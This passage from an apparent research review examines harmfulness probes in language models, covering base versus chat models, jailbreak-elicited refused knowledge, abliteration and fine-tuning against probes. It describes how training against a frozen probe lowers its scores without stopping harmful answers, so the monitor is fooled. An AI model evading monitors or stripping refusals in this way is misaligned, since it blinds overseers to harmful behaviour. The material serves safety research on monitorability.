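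The cleaned prompts still can't show whether the probe recognizes harmful requests or just harmful words, because cleaning removes the harmful words. Pretraining teaches the model which words are related, so a direction learned on one set of dangerous words could also work on others. XSTest's pairs are more informative because the same alarming word appears in both the safe and the unsafe prompt.

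### What pretraining already supplies

If probes detect something beyond wording, it may come from pretraining. Lee and colleagues' newly trained probes scored almost as well in three base models (0.907 to 0.944) as in the chat models built from them (0.946 to 0.976), using the same tokeniser and chat template for both. Every base-model score was at least 0.061 above the word classifier's best result. They conclude that the separability that survives an attack is a property of the pretrained representation.

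AUROC was higher for the chat models than for the base models at every depth, by 0.026 to 0.043. At layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.944 for the base model and 0.972 for the chat model, which corresponds to about 20% more separation between the classes if the scores are normally distributed. This gain can't all be attributed to safety training, because the chat models had also received a lot of other training and the template was unfamiliar to the base models.

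After the attack, frozen probes on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.824 to 0.942 on new prompts. Fresh probes on its base model, which had never learned to refuse, reached 0.915 to 0.944. The comparison is rough because the prompts differ and a frozen probe is at a disadvantage, but the attacked model's scores are not evidence that anything from safety training survived.

Wang and colleagues also found little difference between base and chat models. Probes trained on BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca caught the following shares of AdvBench:

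| Family | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 33.1% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.7% | 43.4% |

They describe the chat models as marginally better on new data, but that is true of only one of the three.

Safety training may not need to teach a model much about recognizing harm, because refusals are often formulaic. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, found that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful prompts began with "I cannot provide information". They also fine-tuned a model on a mixture of benign and harmful instructions, giving every harmful one the same answer. When that answer was a refusal, the model learned it within about 100 steps and also gave it to new harmful prompts. When it was an unrelated sentence, the model learned it just as fast. If the model still answered the benign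 instructions normally, it must already have been able to tell the two kinds apart, whether by meaning or by wording.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* also reports that post-training mainly changes how models produce refusals. After post-training, the MLPs' contribution to refusal was more concentrated in the late layers.

For monitoring, it doesn't matter whether the signal comes from pretraining or safety training, as long as it separates the harmful prompts the monitor will receive from the harmless ones.

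### Refused knowledge in instruction-tuned models

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, used probes to predict a model's answers to questions that chat models often refuse, such as the average IQ of a country. Such a question may have no correct answer, and the probe's target is the number the model itself would give.

They used jailbreaks to get these numbers from three chat models. Separately, they gave each model the neutral sentence "This document describes" followed by the name of a country, occupation, political figure or invented person. A linear regression then predicted the jailbroken answer from the activation at the last token. In Gemma-2-9B, the predictions correlated with the answers at around 0.7 for most attributes and above 0.9 for some. The two smaller models gave weaker results.

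To see whether this knowledge predates instruction tuning, Shrivastava and Holtzman trained probes on the base models, which answered the questions without a jailbreak. They applied these probes unchanged to the chat models and compared the predictions with the chat models' jailbroken answers. The base-model probes did about as well as probes trained on the chat models for many attributes, but often did much worse for political figures and invented names.

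This fits Tsatsos's finding that harmfulness probes trained on base models work on chat models. Both suggest that refusal training leaves much of the pretrained representation in place. Neither result covers fine-tuning that removes refusals. Knowing the answer to a question is also different from recognising that the question is harmful.

Shrivastava and Holtzman also argue that the models use the decoded information. They had the jailbroken chat models choose between pairs of entities, such as which of two occupations has the higher average IQ, and built a ranking from up to 15,000 choices. For some attributes, this ranking correlated with the probe's predictions at above 0.7. The probe was not trained on comparisons, so its predictions evidently capture something general about the model's answers. But the correlation does not show that the choices depend on the direction the probe found.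 The choices and the direction could both reflect other information elsewhere in the activations.

### Decoding and use

Information can be present in an activation without affecting what the network does next. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows this in image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the tokens covering the objects, yet replacing those tokens' activations did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count. A probe's accuracy can therefore overstate or understate a layer's importance.

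The same gap appears with harmful requests. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) studied Qwen2.5-Omni, which accepts speech. Harmful and benign requests were separable with an AUROC of at least 0.997 at every layer tested, perhaps helped by the benign prompts' fixed templates. To test whether the model used the difference at a given layer, the researchers removed the corresponding direction there. If v is that direction, with length 1, removal replaces x with

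x − (v·x)v.

At layer 16, this lowered the model's preference for refusing by 7.10 on the study's scale, from a starting value of 6.85. At layer 8, the preference fell by only 0.103.

Layer 8 may still matter, because removing the directions at layers 8 to 15 together did affect refusal. Later layers can write the same information back into the residual stream, so removing it at a single layer may understate its role.

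A probe can also read information along a direction that the rest of the network does not use. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) examined Ouro models, which pass each input through the same layers several times. After one pass, a newly trained probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.960 to 0.982 in three models. But in two of them, the refusal direction after one pass was 61° to 66° from the final refusal direction. In the third, the angle was only 33°, and that model lost the least refusal behaviour when it ran fewer passes.

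Harmful fine-tuning could cause a similar mismatch. If it rotates the harmfulness direction, a retrained probe can adapt, but the model's later layers may not. That would help explain why Tian and colleagues' fine-tuned models complied with harmful requests even though retrained probes still worked. This is a hypothesis, and three Ouro models are too few to establish that the angle causes the loss of refusals.

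A harmfulness signal that a probe can read does not guarantee a refusal, even when the signal affects the model's output. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts in *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe at layer 20 classified the prompt as dangerous, but the model still gave a harmful answer. Another experiment transferred the layer-16 state from a harmful request into a run on a harmless task about software vulnerabilities. The model began with something like a refusal and then explained how developers could fix the flaws, so the transferred state affected the answer without fully determining it.

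Zhao and colleagues' steering experiments show that the harmfulness direction affects the judgements of unmodified chat models. To test this in a model that has lost its refusals, a researcher would have to ask the model for a judgement, as in the reply inversion task, and see whether the direction still changes it. Checking for refusals would not be enough, because if adding the direction no longer produced them, fine-tuning might only have broken the link between harm and refusal.

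Steering along a direction that classifies prompts well can also fail for other reasons. In the Olmo 3 experiment, directions from the earliest checkpoints classified prompts well, but steering the finished chat model with them made it incoherent or did not reliably control its refusals. Directions from later in pretraining had modest effects, and those from post-training had much larger ones. The early failures are unsurprising because the network's activations were organised quite differently at that stage, but they confirm that a high AUROC does not show that the model uses a direction.

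### Is safety separate from general ability?

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested five Llama and Qwen models and found no set of directions, in the weights or the activations, that was specific to safety. This seems to conflict with the success of probes.

For the weights, Ponkshe and colleagues found the directions that accounted for most of the difference between a base model and its aligned version. They then fine-tuned the aligned model and kept only the part of the new update that lay along those directions. After training on harmful answers, this part made the model more harmful than an equally large random part did. After training on maths, it made the model better at maths. Removing the same directions from an update that mixed maths with harmful examples reduced both the harmfulness and the improvement in maths. Ponkshe and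 colleagues conclude that the directions matter for learning in general, so a defence that filters them out will also make the model less capable.

The two effects sometimes differed in strength. In Llama-2-7B, keeping half of the main directions gave a harmfulness score of 2.61 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.09 for a random half. The corresponding maths scores were 26% and 25%. These results are consistent with shared directions, but some directions may matter more for safety.

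Their activation experiment is closer to probing. For each set of prompts, they found the smallest group of directions that captured a chosen share of the activations' total squared size. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are the directions for two sets, k₁ and k₂ in number, their overlap is

|Q₁ᵀQ₂|² / min(k₁, k₂),

where |·|² is the sum of squared entries. It is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if one contains the other. Maths problems overlapped with harmful prompts more than chance would predict, and sometimes more than two sets of harmful prompts overlapped with each other.

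But overlap does not measure whether a probe can tell the sets apart. Suppose harmful activations centre on +m along some direction v and harmless ones on −m, with the same scatter in every other direction. A subspace that contains v also contains −v, so both sets span the same subspace and the overlap is 1. If m is large compared with the scatter along v, a linear probe still separates the sets almost perfectly. Maths problems and hateful statements differ so obviously that a probe would almost certainly separate them, whatever their overlap.

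Ponkshe and colleagues say in an appendix that their results are compatible with steering. They accept that a direction in one model can strongly affect refusal, but reject the stronger assumption that a stable subspace encodes safety alone and can be edited without affecting other abilities. Their summary that safety is "not linearly separable" is easy to misread as a claim about probes. In probe studies, changing an activation along the probe's direction may therefore affect more than how the model handles harm.

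### Controls for a convincing study

A study that wants to show that a fine-tuned model still recognises harm would need several controls:

- **Matched prompts.** Each harmful prompt should have a harmless partner with the same form and, where possible, the same alarming words. The training data needs such pairs as well as the test data, and both members of a pair should stay on the same side of the split.
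- **Baselines without a trained model.** A text classifier and a probe on an untrained network should face the same unseen prompts as the main probe.
- **A second prompt set from different authors.** Reporting both AUROC and the share of prompts flagged at the original threshold would distinguish a poor ranking from a shift in scores.
- **The base model.** A fresh probe on the base model, given identical tokens, shows how much of the signal was there before safety training.
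- **A causal test in the fine-tuned model.** This means adding and removing the probe's direction, at several layers together as well as singly, and comparing the effect with that of random directions of the same length. The outcome should be the model's judgement of a request, with a separate check that its general ability is intact.

Lee and colleagues' work on Llama-3.1-8B includes a word baseline, unseen prompts and the base model. Its probe prompts all come from PKU-SafeRLHF. Its patching experiments replace whole activations or restore other directions, so they do not test the direction the probe uses.

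## Fine-tuning with the probe in the training objective

In most of the fine-tuning described so far, probe scores changed only as a side effect. Training can also target the probe directly, by pushing the model to lower the harmfulness score the probe gives it. Training against a monitor can stop it from detecting a behaviour without removing the behaviour.

Libon, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) studied when this happens in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. An earlier version appeared at an ICML workshop as *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* (2026). They aimed to make unsafe models safer, and started from two models with no working refusals: an abliterated Llama 3 8B Instruct, and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which its developer released without any moderation mechanism.

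### The training objective

At each of up to 50 training steps, the model answers eight harmful and eight benign prompts in at most 256 tokens each. A probe reads the residual stream at layer 19 and scores every token of the answers. Training then adjusts LoRA matrices of rank 64 to reduce a loss of the form

L = average over answer tokens of max(0, m + sₜ) + β · KL(p_original ‖ p_tuned),

where sₜ is the probe's score at token t and m is a safety margin. The first term falls to zero once every token scores below −m, so training stops pushing on tokens that already look safe.

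The second term penalises drift from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, which is zero if they are identical. Libon and colleagues compute it on reference answers to ordinary instructions, with β set to 16 for Mistral and 4 for Llama. Without this term, training could improve the probe term by degrading the model's general abilities.

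The probe learns from 750 harmful and 750 benign answers in BeaverTails, and every token of an answer gets that answer's label. Libon and colleagues compare three ways of handling the probe during training:

- A frozen probe keeps the weights it learned on the original model.
- A continuously updated probe trains further on the tuned model's activations after each step, starting from its current weights.
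- A retrained probe starts from scratch after each step.

They also tried a nonlinear detector, which they call a polytope. It transforms the activation and then applies 16 linear probes, any one of which can mark a token as harmful.

### Why the frozen probe fails

With a frozen probe, the first term of the loss fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers. The average scores of harmful and benign answers fell together until the harmful average crossed the old boundary. This is the same uniform shift that makes a fixed threshold fail, but here the training objective rewarded it.

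The form of the loss helps to explain the shift. Since sₜ = w·xₜ + b, moving a token's activation along −w lowers its score fastest, and this direction is the same for every token. One common shift can therefore lower all the scores without changing how harmful and benign answers differ. The KL term may not prevent this, because it depends on the output probabilities, and later layers can compensate for a constant shift at layer 19.

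New probes fitted to these models had an AUROC of 0.88 in Mistral and 0.90 in Llama, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. So harmfulness was still linearly decodable, but the old probes' decision boundaries were in the wrong place.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, measured how well a frozen probe still ranks answers after its output has been used in training. They fine-tuned the pretrained model Gemma-3-1B on 10,000 toxic comments and added a frozen toxicity probe's output to the loss as a penalty. The probe's AUROC was 0.942 afterwards, compared with 0.974 after the same training without the penalty, while newly trained probes reached 0.973. Wehner and Fritz believe that the probe's scores fell but mostly kept their order, so a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy. The penalty barely reduced toxicity, with 35% of answers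 toxic when it was used and 38% when it was not, up from 22% before training. They ran each experiment once and describe the results as noisy.

### Harmfulness and utility

Updating the probe after each training step puts its boundary back between the harmful and benign examples, wherever their activations have moved. Shifting all the activations in one direction therefore lowers the loss only briefly.

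Libon and colleagues measured harmfulness with the scoring method from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), in which a language model judges each answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives the formula:

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness)/2.

Refusal is 1 if the model refused and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings are rescaled from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means no harmful help, and 1 means a specific and convincing harmful answer.

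The table shows the average score on 40 direct requests from ClearHarm, a set of harmful prompts kept out of training. Utility is the average accuracy on tests of general knowledge, grade-school maths and instruction following. For each run, Libon and colleagues considered only checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the original utility and chose the one that was least harmful on a separate prompt set.

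| Training | Mistral: harmfulness | Mistral: utility | Llama: harmfulness | Llama: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.73 | 47% | 0.76 | 56% |
| Linear probe, frozen | 0.61 | 48% | 0.53 | 55% |
| Linear probe, updated | 0.06 | 45% | 0.22 | 54% |
| Linear probe, retrained | 0.09 | 45% | 0.10 | 53% |
| Polytope, frozen | 0.67 | 47% | 0.63 | 55% |
| Polytope, updated | 0.01 | 45% | 0.05 | 56% |
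| Polytope, retrained | 0.05 | 44% | 0.22 | 56% |

The ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its refusals intact, scored 0.09 for harmfulness and 55% for utility, so some of the probe-trained models matched it on direct requests.

Only the large differences in the table are reliable. When Libon and colleagues scored the Llama checkpoints on the same 40 prompts for another experiment, the model trained with an updated linear probe got 0.35 and the one trained with a retrained polytope got 0.38, instead of 0.22 for both. The gap between frozen and adapting probes remains despite this variation, but the table doesn't show whether updating or retraining works better. The utility tests contain only 485 questions, so differences of one or two points mean little.

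### What the safer models write

The probe-trained models rarely refused explicitly. In the chosen checkpoints with updated probes, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of answers to harmful prompts. The models more often changed the subject or reinterpreted the request, such as by answering a request about bombs with a recipe. Other answers appeared to comply but contained only placeholders or code that did nothing. A large share of the answers, especially from Mistral, was broken text such as endlessly repeated phrases.

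The workshop version's abstract describes the change as soft refusals and cheerful pivots to harmless content. The later paper describes a worse result, in which the model breaks down when asked for something harmful and so has not learned to decline. The harmfulness score cannot distinguish these breakdowns from the behavior described in the abstract. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) reproduces a version of the judge's instructions that counts an answer with no relevant content as a refusal, and broken text would also score low for specificity.

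Libon and colleagues attribute these answers to the objective, which does not specify what a good response looks like. Harmless requests were mostly unaffected, with the models refusing at most 6% of XSTest's safe prompts. The method does not always produce broken answers. In a parallel experiment on Qwen3-14B, training against an updated linear dishonesty probe raised an honesty score from 0.47 to 0.63, and the answers stayed coherent.

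Libon and colleagues also tried to abliterate the chosen checkpoints. Abliteration raised the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct's harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of the four models trained with updated detectors by only −0.03 to +0.07. A model that seldom refuses outright may depend little on a refusal direction, which would explain this resistance. The models trained with retrained detectors were less resistant, and three of the four became more harmful by 0.18 to 0.22.

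### Whether harm can still be read

After training with updated or retrained detectors, newly fitted linear probes had a best-layer AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, at most 0.04 below that of the starting models. The workshop version reports that harmful and benign activations remained separable at every layer. The later paper adds that some later layers became harder to monitor when training used retrained detectors, so an operator who cannot choose a new layer after training might see a larger drop in AUROC.

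The original probe would probably perform worse, because the probes' directions rotated by up to about 90° during training, which could leave the original direction nearly irrelevant. Angles between fitted probes can exaggerate the change, though. Wehner and Fritz trained ten toxicity probes on separate samples from one dataset, in a single unchanged model, and the probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.25, or about 75°.

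These results are hard to compare with those of earlier sections because these probes score answers, while most of the others score requests. A request stays the same after fine-tuning, so any change in its score must come from the model. An answer can change, and its score can fall simply because the model has written something harmless. Libon and colleagues avoided this problem in the main AUROC test by using existing BeaverTails answers. The test therefore shows that the tuned models process harmful and harmless text differently when given it, but not whether they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones before they begin to answer.

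The probes may simply be responding to vocabulary. In one example, a tuned Llama model turned a bomb request into a dessert recipe, and a newly fitted probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". Libon and colleagues take this as a sign that the harmful concept remains detectable even in a harmless answer, but a probe that had only learned to react to the word would also give it high scores.

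The continued success of new probes is relevant to a dispute about whether developers should train on model internals. Critics worry that doing so will ruin the tools needed to audit a model. Neel Nanda, in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training* (2026), is unsure whether the practice would benefit frontier models but argues that not researching it would be a clear mistake. Libon and colleagues' findings partly ease the critics' worry, for two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and an auditor who can fit a new probe. The results from the frozen regime are less reassuring for an auditor who has only the old probe.

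### Four hundred benign conversations

Libon and colleagues then tested whether the safety gained from this training would last through ordinary fine-tuning. They took the four Llama models trained with updated or retrained detectors, merged the LoRA matrices into the weights, and trained new rank-16 matrices on 400 conversations. The share of harmful conversations ranged from none to all. Each run made three passes over the data, or 75 weight updates, and they repeated it with three seeds.

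Fine-tuning on benign conversations alone undid the safety training in all four models. The table gives the average harmfulness score on the 40 ClearHarm requests for three of them and for the ordinary chat model. A newer version of the judge scored these answers, so the starting values differ slightly from those above.

| Model | Before | After 400 benign conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Updated polytope | 0.09 | 0.83 |
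| Retrained linear probe | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Retrained polytope | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| Ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The ordinary model's result shows that these conversations do not remove conventional refusals. It also fits Guo and colleagues' finding that a small benign LoRA fine-tune had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When at least a fifth of the conversations were harmful, the ordinary model lost its safety too, and every model had a harmfulness score between 0.66 and 0.87. In these cases, the model trained with an updated polytope did somewhat better than the ordinary one, scoring up to 0.20 lower. Oddly, the updated-polytope model was less harmful after training on the mixture with 20% harmful conversations (0.66) than after training on benign ones alone (0.83).

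Libon and colleagues' untested explanation is that each probe-trained model is the abliterated Llama plus one small LoRA update, which further fine-tuning may override. The ordinary model's refusals come from much longer training. If this is right, safety added by any similarly small update should be equally fragile, whether or not a probe was involved. One could test this by repeating the experiment on Mistral, which they also made safer with LoRA and DPO, lowering its harmfulness score from 0.73 to 0.11 with 5,000 preference pairs.

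How a model avoids harm may matter as well as the size of the update, though this is also untested. These models avoided harm largely by giving evasive, empty or broken answers, and training on fluent, helpful conversations discourages such answers. It might therefore restore useful answers to harmful requests as well as harmless ones, whereas a model that has learned to refuse explicitly can become more fluent and still refuse.

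The experiment measured only the models' answers. Fitting probes on both requests and answers, before and after the 400 conversations, would show whether the activations returned to their earlier state along with the behaviour.
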